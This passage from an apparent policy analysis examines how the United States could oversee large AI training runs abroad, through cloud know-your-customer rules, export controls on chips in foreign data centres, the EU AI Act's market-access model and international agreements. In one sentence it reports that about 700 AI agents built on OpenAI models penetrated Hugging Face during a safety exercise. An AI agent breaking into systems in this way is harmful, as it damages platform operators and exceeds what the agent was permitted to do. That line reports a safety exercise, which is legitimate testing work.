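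Identifying the parent would not by itself make the rental illegal. Egan and Heim propose a separate rule that would require a licence to supply above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Under the 2024 proposal, the Secretary could have restricted accounts for people in China or those acting on their behalf. A subsidiary that managed its own projects from Singapore could have argued that it was neither in China nor acting for anyone there.

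American officials would find it harder to identify a customer who rents through a foreign reseller. Suppose a Dutch reseller rents chips in Virginia and sublets them to a Brazilian laboratory. The reseller would verify the laboratory and report its training run to the American provider, which would forward the report to Commerce. The laboratory would need the licence, even though it might never have dealt with the American provider. The provider would see the load on its chips but would depend on the reseller to identify the laboratory.

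A longer chain of resellers would weaken the arrangement further. If the Dutch company sublet to a second reseller in Dubai, the Dubai company would have no account with the American provider and might fall outside the definition of a foreign reseller. The Dutch company would have to identify the Dubai company, but perhaps not the Dubai company's customer, the Brazilian laboratory. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant. A statute could also require every reseller in the chain to disclose the final user of a large cluster.

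| Foreign renter | Who checks identity | Who reports to Commerce | Who would hold the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| French developer in Virginia | American provider | American provider | French developer |
| French developer in Norway, renting from the American company or its branch | American provider | American provider | French developer, if Congress extended the licence abroad |
| French developer in Norway, renting from a Norwegian subsidiary that owns the servers | Nobody | Nobody | French developer, only if Congress also covered providers' subsidiaries |
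| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company in Virginia | American provider | American provider | Singapore subsidiary |
| Brazilian laboratory renting Virginia capacity from a Dutch reseller | Dutch reseller | American provider, using the reseller's report | Brazilian laboratory |

The Johor example would fall outside all of these arrangements, because it involves no American provider.

### Confidentiality, cost and lost business

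Cloud customers expect privacy, and some providers sell services designed so that even the provider can't read the customer's data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only customers' identities and chip-hours, which providers already record. Heim and colleagues add that European data-protection law protects individuals much more strictly than it protects companies, and that few individuals rent tens of thousands of chips.

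These replies address the fear that providers would read customers' code, but they are less convincing about what the American government would learn. Officials would learn from a report that a French company was starting a large run and who was paying for it, information that could be valuable to a competitor. Tan notes that American intelligence agencies can already collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and sees this as a possible reason to keep Chinese developers on American servers. A French developer could reasonably worry about the same kind of collection. Congress could limit how agencies use the reports, but foreign customers would have to trust that the limits worked.

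The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the annualised cost of its 2024 proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide partly because officials did not know whether 25 companies would have to comply or as many as 1,837. They expected a report on a training run to take about 20 minutes, so most of the cost objection concerns the identity checks, which would have applied to every foreign account, including free trials. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for ordinary accounts and thorough ones only above the compute threshold, where the few customers each spend tens of millions of dollars. This answers the objection well for a training rule, because enforcing one does not require identifying someone who rents a single server.

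Losing customers is a more serious concern. Companies warned the Department that foreign customers might move to providers headquartered elsewhere, and Egan and Heim accept that American providers could become less attractive over time if the United States acts alone. They rely on the size of the American cloud industry in the short term and on similar rules in allied countries later. Heim and colleagues also consider adoption by several countries essential, and acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to win contracts from foreign governments.

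A slow licensing process would drive away more customers than a short reporting requirement, especially if a French or Japanese provider had enough chips. Tan adds that data-centre owners in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid American checks on their customers. He also notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export, so this risk is greater in the long run than now.

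### Different treatment for foreign and American customers

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider in Virginia would have reported a French developer's run but not an American developer's run in the same building. Executive Order 14110 narrowed this difference by separately requiring companies to report their own large models. Now that the order has been revoked, a law that restored only the providers' reports would single out foreign developers.

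There is a practical argument for treating foreign and American developers differently. American officials can demand documents from an American developer and fine it directly, but they may be able to reach a foreign developer with no American assets only through its cloud provider. This justifies asking the provider for more help with foreign customers, but not exempting American developers from the underlying duty, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it.

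Heim and colleagues would have providers record and check American customers who use computing at frontier scale, too. This would also simplify the provider's job. The 2024 proposal already required basic information from every customer, because a provider can't tell which ones are foreign until it asks. If one rule covered all large customers, a mistake about nationality would matter much less.

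### Google as both provider and developer

The 2024 proposal depended on a foreign customer with an account, so it was a poor fit for Google, which rents capacity to other developers but also trains Gemini on its own chips. If Google's staff in California started a run on Google's servers, there would be no foreign customer and nothing to report. If DeepMind Technologies started the run from London, a foreign company would be involved, but it might not have an account because it could receive an internal allocation of chips.

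Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to escape oversight by calling its use of computing internal. Egan and Heim also considered it desirable to cover in-house computing, but thought this would probably require authority beyond the 2021 order. Congress could provide that authority by treating any allocation of chips above the threshold as a reportable transaction, even one between two teams in the same company.

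That would bring Google within the rule but leave it to police itself. An independent provider that cuts off an unlicensed developer loses a customer, whereas Google would have to stop its own flagship model based on its own measurements and then report itself. Providers that invest in their customers have a milder conflict of interest. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing.

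Google also has a conflict of interest because it competes with Anthropic. A duty to ask large customers about their plans would give Google's cloud business information that Google DeepMind would like to have. The law could have developers declare their plans directly to the government, so that the provider only had to confirm the customer's identity and chip-hours.

Google would need someone else to check the figures for its own models. Congress could apply the licence requirement and reporting duty directly to Google as the developer, and have an independent auditor compare its reports with the usage logs and the data centre's electricity use. Falsifying all three consistently would take the cooperation of many employees. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to staff who report violations, which would be especially useful at a company with no outside provider to notice a discrepancy.

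## The case for controlling American chips in foreign data centres

Neither an ownership rule nor a cloud-provider rule would apply to the French company in the Johor example. American export law does apply to the chips it rents. The case for a chip rule is that Congress could build on that law to cover training runs in which no American company takes part.

BIS can also threaten to refuse foreign data centre operators the next generation of chips, and they take that threat seriously as long as they have few alternatives.

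The main objection is that the government designed the existing controls for a different purpose, to keep computing power away from particular countries. They therefore depend on who the customer is and how much capacity it uses, and hardly ever on what it trains.

### How export law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, apply to items such as chips, servers and software, and continue to apply as those items change hands, whatever the owner's nationality. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", meaning a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. The Japanese operator in Johor would therefore need a licence from BIS to sell its H100s to a company in Shanghai, even if no American took part in the sale.

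Many H100s never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains the version that BIS introduced in October 2022, which covers any advanced chip made directly from American technology or software, or produced even partly with American equipment. Every chip factory used some American equipment at the time, so the rule covered every advanced graphics processor in the world. Chinese factories may eventually manage without American machines, but the rule would still cover Nvidia's chips because of their design.

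Chip controls largely avoid the problem that the FRONTIER Act would have with the presumption against extraterritoriality. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which expressly covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers by foreigners, so a court could hardly read it as purely domestic. The controls are harder to justify under international law, because it is doubtful that a chip's American design gives the United States a genuine connection to everything anyone later does with it.

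### Why renting out chips did not count as an export

When the French company rents the H100s in Johor, the chips stay there. The company sends code and data over the internet and gets a trained model back. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing power was outside the EAR because it did not send the customer any commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

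That advice left a large gap in the controls on China. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers such a company's subsidiaries in other countries, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Yet a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could apparently rent a thousand H100s from a local data centre, even though a supplier needed a licence to sell it one.

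Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), much of this is due to data centres built to sell computing power to China, and some is probably due to smuggling.

BIS did place some limits on rentals. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese-headquartered companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained models capable of supporting such uses could be placed on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. These warnings would have made little difference to a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model.

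### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also made model weights a controlled item. Weights are the parameters that a training run produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

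The control covered closed weights, which are those the developer has not published, from models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) adds that the control excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one. The government therefore used a training-compute threshold to decide which models needed an export licence.

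A second foreign direct product rule extended this control to models trained abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) sets out the conditions. BIS treated a foreign data centre as a kind of factory. If the data centre, or a major component of it, consisted of controlled chips, a model above the threshold trained there was subject to American law.

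In the Johor case, the French company could have trained its model without asking BIS. It would then have needed a licence to send the weights from Malaysia to Paris, unless an exception applied. An exception probably would have applied, because France and the parent company's home country, Canada, were both on the list of allied countries. The company would have had to store the weights in a facility that met American security standards. A Malaysian company training the same model in the same building could not have used that exception, because Malaysia was not on the list.

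The control on weights could also have affected training inside the United States. BIS told American cloud providers to watch for possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

Gibson Dunn expected few closed models to fall outside the new direct product rule, since nearly all advanced chips depended on American technology. But the firm doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, and thought it unclear whether foreign developers would know that the US claimed jurisdiction over their models, let alone accept it. The doubt is reasonable, because developers can send weights over the internet without the customs inspection that is at least possible for a shipment of servers.

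The rule also limited where American companies could put their chips. A large company could get a general authorisation to build data centres in countries that were not close allies. In return, an American company had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and its listed allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. BIS measured these shares by the total processing performance of the company's own chips.

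An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. The 90-day run in the earlier example needs about 32,500, so the company could have trained two such models in Malaysia at once. It could instead have put all 500,000 of its remaining chips in Norway, a listed ally. These limits would have kept most of American companies' capacity in the United States and allied countries without requiring any particular training run to take place there.

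Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission also removed the control on model weights and the direct product rule for models.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with a narrower control on foreign data centres that serve companies from certain countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign that parts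 of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. A person needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if all of the following are true:

1. The chips are going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
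3. The access is for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country.
4. The person knows this.

The listed countries are Macau and the 22 members of Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only link is digital. A Chinese company that rented 400 H100s in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Jakarta would exceed the threshold, although neither site would alone. The article in National Law Review does not explain how cloud companies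 should apply this test in practice, and many of them connect all their sites to some degree. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping capacity for listed-country customers separate.

The headquarters test extends to a customer's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as a listed-country customer. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal, the same subsidiary would have counted as Singaporean. But a company could move its head office from Beijing to Singapore while Chinese investors kept most of its shares. National Law Review reports that BIS expects data centres to check whether people in listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, partly to prevent evasion through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)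 goes further and describes companies under such ownership or control as covered by the licence requirement. The text quoted by other law firms mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents, so the requirement is probably limited to those, but a cautious supplier would also check ownership.

A separate BIS rule uses a percentage instead, extending restrictions on certain listed companies to affiliates in which they own at least 50%. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025, and the Federal Register notice set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Section 744.24 has its own test and does not depend on that rule.

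**Changes of use.** The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. Suppose the Japanese operator in Johor bought its H100s for Japanese customers and then rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS would treat the change as a transfer (in-country), and the operator would need a licence even though the chips had not moved. WilmerHale note that this duty can fall on an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-headquartered operators are not exempt. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers about the duty.

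Normally the EAR do not cover a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. The November rule removes this *de minimis* exemption for anyone who knows of a prohibited use, so they cannot avoid the controls by putting American chips into a foreign-made server.

A chip supplier must find out who a data centre's customers are, get the data centre's records of its checks on them, and be able to give those records to BIS. If the data centre refuses or lacks adequate information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This resembles the know-your-customer duties proposed for American cloud companies, but here a Japanese or Malaysian operator has to make the checks to keep buying chips.

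Jones Day write that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies headquartered in listed countries. If the French company trained a model in Johor under contract for a Chinese company, the operator might need a licence even though its customer is French. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating a training run, although the requirement still depends on where the company receiving the model is headquartered.

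**Existing contracts.** Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to listed-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant" or identify which prohibition the licence would exempt the data centre from. BIS appears to use "significant" to mean capacity above the 12,000,000 threshold.

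A data centre needs no licence if it provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. The chips must also be used for nothing else, so a Chinese retailer that ran its product suggestions and a chatbot on the same 1,000 chips would not qualify.

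No general licence exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. It can also tell an individual company that a particular shipment needs a licence.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the customer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users unusually high in these countries, and may add others. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that licence reviews take account of how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

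The licence requirement does not apply to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report identifying the parties and their ultimate parents and giving the type, performance and quantity of the chips.

The Japanese operator in Johor would therefore need a licence to import another 32,500 H100s, even if all its customers were French. An American cloud company that built a data centre next door could receive the same chips without a licence, though it would still have to comply with section 744.24 if it rented 758 of them to a Chinese company. The exclusion gives American companies an advantage in Malaysia. That advantage also helps American regulators, since they have more power over an American operator than over a Japanese one.

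### What 12,000,000 aggregate TPP means

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations. Multiplying trillions of operations by bits gives 15,832 in both cases, so a customer cannot change its cluster's TPP by changing precision.

The number of H100s needed to exceed the limit is:

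12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold with newer hardware. According to the National Law Review article, it would take 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would fit in five racks of 72. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed each customer more than twice the threshold, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence.

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, it would perform:

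758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

At that rate, the cluster would take about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. That would fall to seven years at 60% utilisation, or to a little over five using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. In a typical 90-day run, the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European Union's lower threshold.

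Capacity thresholds and training-run thresholds therefore cover different customers. The table is based on H100s in one data centre in Johor, at 40% utilisation over 90 days. Its last column is based on a training-compute rule that applied to American chips anywhere.

| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Computation in 90 days | Section 744.24 | Training rule at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company training on 700 chips | 11.1 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Not covered |
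| Chinese company running a chatbot on 1,000 chips | 15.8 million | No training | Licence needed | Not covered |
| French company training on 32,500 chips | 515 million | About 10^26 | Not covered, unless it serves a listed-country company | Covered |
| Chinese company training on 32,500 chips | 515 million | About 10^26 | Licence needed | Covered |

The low limit makes sense if the rule's purpose is to limit how much computing power China gets, because inference matters as well as training, and many clusters of 1,000 chips could add up to a large amount of computing power. It makes much less sense as a safety measure, because it would cover a Chinese shop's chatbot in Johor but not a French model more than forty times the size of anything 758 chips could train in the same period.

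A capacity threshold would, however, be easier for operators to apply, because they know how many chips they have promised a customer before the customer turns them on. To apply a threshold in operations, they would have to predict how long the training run would last and how efficiently the chips would work. Congress could use capacity to decide which customers an operator must ask about their plans, and the size of the training run to decide which of those customers need a licence. A cluster needs about 8,000 H100s, or 127 million TPP, to finish 10^26 operations within a year at 40% utilisation. A questioning threshold at that level would affect far fewer customers than the one in section 744.24.

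### Why American data centres fall outside the rule

A Chinese company that needs BIS's permission to use 1,000 H100s in Johor can rent them in Virginia without it, because section 744.24 regulates exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Chips that a supplier installs in Virginia have not been exported, and renting them out there isn't a transfer (in-country), which the EAR define as a change within a foreign country. The article in National Law Review adds that a note to the section refers to the "foreign data center" and that the rule's introduction refers to data centres outside the United States.

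Other law firms read it the same way. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators at non-American data centres, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS describing the targets as "overseas data centers".

Export law covers foreign sites but leaves out domestic ones. This gap would be hard to defend if the government wanted to keep computing power from Chinese companies altogether, but it is easier to defend as a way to keep foreign developers where American officials can watch them and switch off their access. A safety rule that relied on export law would also need a territorial or cloud-provider rule to cover domestic sites.

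### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This claim has a respectable basis in export law, which has long regulated what buyers do with an item as well as where it goes. For example, a supplier may need a licence for an ordinary product if it knows that the buyer will use it in a missile programme. On this view, providing computing power to a Chinese company is another use of a chip, so BIS can restrict the chip without claiming power over the service.

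BIS also says that part of the restriction already existed under the 2023 rule on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. It reads that rule as covering exports to a data centre where such a company would be the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The 50% test and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold overlap only partly. A Chinese company using 600 chips in a data centre of 1,000 would meet the 50% test but stay below 12,000,000 TPP. One using 1,000 chips in a data centre of 32,500 would exceed 12,000,000 TPP but use only 3% of the capacity.

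Critics note that BIS's earlier guidance said providing computing power was outside the EAR. WilmerHale observe that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this authority. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and the National Law Review article is openly sceptical of a prohibition that companies first heard about three years after it supposedly began. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 contract could argue that it had no fair notice.

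The strength of BIS's position depends on which part of the rule is in dispute. If Nvidia ships chips to Johor knowing that a Chinese company will use them, BIS clearly has power over the shipment, because an item is crossing a border. The case is much harder if the Japanese operator has owned the chips for a year and then signs a Chinese customer. The chips don't move and the customer never possesses them, so BIS has to argue that a new customer changes the chips' "end use", and that this change is a transfer the statute lets it regulate.

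If BIS can treat service to a Chinese company as a prohibited use of a chip, it could perhaps treat an unlicensed training run above 10^26 operations as one too. BIS would then have a worldwide training-compute rule without a new law from Congress. A court might read the statute more narrowly for that reason, particularly now that *Loper Bright* has ended deference to agencies' interpretations.

Getting the question before a court could be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal regulations, so a court might consider the question only when a company contests a penalty. A foreign data centre has a strong reason to avoid such a dispute, because it needs BIS's approval for its next order of chips.

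### The Remote Access Security Act and the defence bill

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS would no longer need to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of chips that have not moved.

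The House text would also reach further geographically than the November rule. It covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, even if the item is in the United States. BIS could therefore regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia. The wording could also cover a French company's rental, since a French company is a foreign person too, but the bill's supporters describe its purpose as restricting foreign adversaries. The Senate's text is narrower, and the reach of any law would depend on how the two chambers settled the difference.

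Even the House version would only give BIS the power to require licences. BIS would still have to write a regulation saying which customers and uses needed one, and it could base any threshold on TPP, operations or neither. The act would give BIS a solid legal basis for checks on foreign renters but, like the 2024 cloud proposal, would not cover American developers.

Neither chamber's version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends. The near-unanimous House vote suggests that the bill would have good prospects if its sponsors reintroduced it. The November rule may have made the bill less urgent, since BIS has already claimed the power over foreign data centres. But if a company successfully challenged that rule, Congress would have an obvious reason to act.

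Supporters of tighter chip controls also want to attach them to the 2027 defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it can carry measures that would not get a vote of their own. As of early December 2026, no chip provision in the bill had become law. This route is uncertain. Last year, negotiators dropped a Senate provision that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, though they kept the law on outbound investment.

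Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help BIS find out whether chips sent to Johor had been moved to Shanghai. It would help less with rentals, because customers can use rented chips remotely without moving them.

### How a chip-based training rule could work

Congress could turn section 744.24 into a safety measure by basing the licence requirement on the size of the training run instead of the location of the customer's headquarters. Using American chips for a run above 10^26 operations would require a licence, whoever the customer was and wherever the chips were. In Johor, the Japanese operator would have to ask the Dutch reseller what its French customer planned to do with 32,500 H100s, and would then refuse to start the contract until that customer had a licence. If the operator went ahead anyway,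 BIS could stop Nvidia from selling it more chips or servicing the ones it had.

Such a rule would cover more foreign training than any of the other approaches, but it would cause the most friction. American officials would decide whether a French company could train a model in Malaysia on servers that a Japanese company had paid for, and all three countries could object. The foreign buyers would also have a new reason to look for chips from other countries, because they would come under American control whenever any customer wanted to train a large model. Under the November rule, most of them can avoid that control by turning away customers from listed countries.

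A more modest option is for BIS to attach conditions to chip licences, as it already does for some sales to China. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), a buyer must screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. BIS could similarly require a data centre in Malaysia to report training runs above 10^26 operations in return for a licence to import new chips. The buyer would accept the condition before receiving the chips, so it would have less reason to complain that the US had claimed jurisdiction unexpectedly.

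However, conditions only work where buyers need a licence. BIS has rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, so a data centre in Norway can generally import the same chips without one, and the French company could move its run there. Conditions also would not apply to chips Malaysian data centres had already bought. A large operator with enough old chips for the run could rent those to the French company and use the new ones for other customers.

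For Google DeepMind, today's chip controls add little to the other approaches. If Google built a data centre in Malaysia, the exclusion for American-headquartered companies would let it receive chips without a licence, and DeepMind could train there because its ultimate parent is also American. A site in Finland would not need the exclusion, because Finland is not one of the five countries. BIS would learn from monthly reports on the Malaysian site how many chips had arrived and how fast they were. It could then work out that Google had enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but not whether Google was using them to train a model or to answer users' questions.

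## The case for market-access conditions and agreements with other states

Opponents of American control over foreign training want the United States to regulate the models that developers sell to Americans, and to leave training abroad to the host state or to agreements between governments.

Tan's discussion of cloud controls contains much of the case for market-access conditions and agreements, although he thinks Washington will eventually need some cloud controls. Restrictions on foreign data centres would reduce host countries' revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory. The Biden administration's chip controls had already drawn sharp reactions from allies as well as adversaries. Cloud companies would also have to do most of the customer checks themselves, because the Bureau of Industry and Security is already stretched by its work on hardware exports.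 Tan adds that Southeast Asian countries that turned away from American chips might also abandon American technical standards.

Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage supply chains that exclude American companies. She does not oppose restrictions as such, since she also co-wrote the know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers and wants stronger enforcement of chip controls.

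### Digital sovereignty

Many governments want computing capacity that no foreign government can cut off, an aim usually called digital sovereignty. In June 2026 the EU unveiled a strategy to reduce its dependence on American technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026). *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) describes a wave of similar measures in the EU and Britain as the United States showed that it could use an AI "kill switch".

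Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, favours alliances over self-sufficiency. In a November interview (IEP Bocconi, *Alberto Alemanno*, 2026), he said that Canada, Japan and South Korea face the same difficulties as Europe and that an alliance might include supply-chain protections.

On 20 November, President Trump gave these governments another reason to worry. He threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad and said he would not allow one proposed in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and did not explain how the tax would work.

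Such a tax would keep more American training at home, where a territorial rule would cover it. But Finland might still want the data centre, and a European company could build it instead. Neither an ownership rule nor a cloud-provider rule would then cover a European developer training there. A strict American training rule could drive business to foreign operators in the same way.

These statements are about dependence on American technology in general, not about a training-compute rule. The objection is much stronger against a licence or a pause than against a duty to report a few very large runs.

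### Other states could claim the same power

Other governments could copy any of the American rules and apply them to training in the United States. China could require its own approval for a training run by a Chinese company's subsidiary in California. With its own version of the cloud-provider rule, the Netherlands could require Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, to report Microsoft's training runs in New Jersey. Nebius agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from a new data centre there.

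A Dutch version of the chip rule would reach much further. Factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to make Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of those machines. If the United States has authority over a chip in Johor because an American company designed it, the Netherlands could have authority over nearly every large training run in the United States because the chips were made with Dutch machines.

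China has already copied this technique. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its approval to export certain products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, even between two other countries. Tan describes the restrictions as retaliation for an American rule on the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies and, in part, for tariffs. Both governments suspended their measures under a one-year truce. In September 2026 they agreed to extend it by two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

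American restraint might not prevent such claims, since China had other reasons to use its control of rare earths. But the United States has more to lose than other countries if the practice spreads, because it hosts over half of the world's computing capacity.

### How the EU AI Act regulates models when they enter the market

A market-access condition is a duty that a developer must meet to offer its model in a country. The country's authority to impose it is territorial, because the sale takes place there, and a developer can avoid the duty by staying out of the market. An American condition would raise few problems under the presumption against extraterritoriality, because the *Abitron* majority required the regulated conduct to happen in the United States, and a sale to an American customer happens there.

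The EU AI Act is the main example. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A developer has the same duties wherever it trains the model, whether in Texas, Norway or both.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

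A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and supplies them to the Commission's AI Office on request. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. European officials can therefore get documents about a training run in Johor from the representative, without Malaysia's help.

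The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

Developers sometimes leave a market rather than meet its conditions. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Fewer developers could do without American customers, so a similar condition in the United States would probably change behaviour more.

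A government that regulates only its own market may avoid arguments about jurisdiction but still face threats over trade. Alemanno told IEP Bocconi that Trump's return to office had an immediate "chilling effect" on officials enforcing the EU's laws on digital services and markets, and that EU institutions had delayed a major investigation of Google. He thinks the American midterm elections have weakened Washington's ability to apply such pressure.

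### Models that stay inside the developer

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but the duty to notify the Commission can arise while training is still under way. A developer that plans to sell the model in Europe should probably notify during training. One that plans to keep the model to itself has a good argument that the Act does not yet apply.

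The Act covers some internal use of models. Its introductory text excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act would probably cover a company that used an unreleased model to run its customer service. It is less clear whether it covers a company that uses one to design its next model, though that could be among the riskiest uses.

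A model can also cause harm before anyone buys it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A rule that applied only from the point of sale would come too late to prevent a similar incident with an unreleased model.

Congress could partly close this gap by making a model's sale depend on how its developer conducted the training. American drug regulation already works like this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a foreign clinical trial as support for a new drug if the researchers followed good clinical practice and the agency can check the data, by inspecting the site if necessary. An AI law could similarly bar the sale of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer had notified officials before training, kept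 its usage logs and admitted an auditor.

In the Johor case, a French company hoping for American customers would then have to comply from the first day of training. But the condition would not let Washington stop the run, and it would have little effect on a laboratory with no plans to sell in the United States. A Chinese developer that published its model's weights for free download would be especially hard to reach, because even if officials forbade American cloud companies to host the model, people could still download copies from abroad.

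### Ways to divide authority by agreement

An agreement could cover training that a market-access condition misses, because the host state would regulate the training run itself. The simplest form is mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's licences. The FDA and European regulators accept each other's inspections of medicine factories in this way, after each side has assessed the other's inspectors. In an AI agreement between the United States and Norway, a licence from either country could cover runs in both, or each country could license only the runs on its own soil and the other would accept the result.

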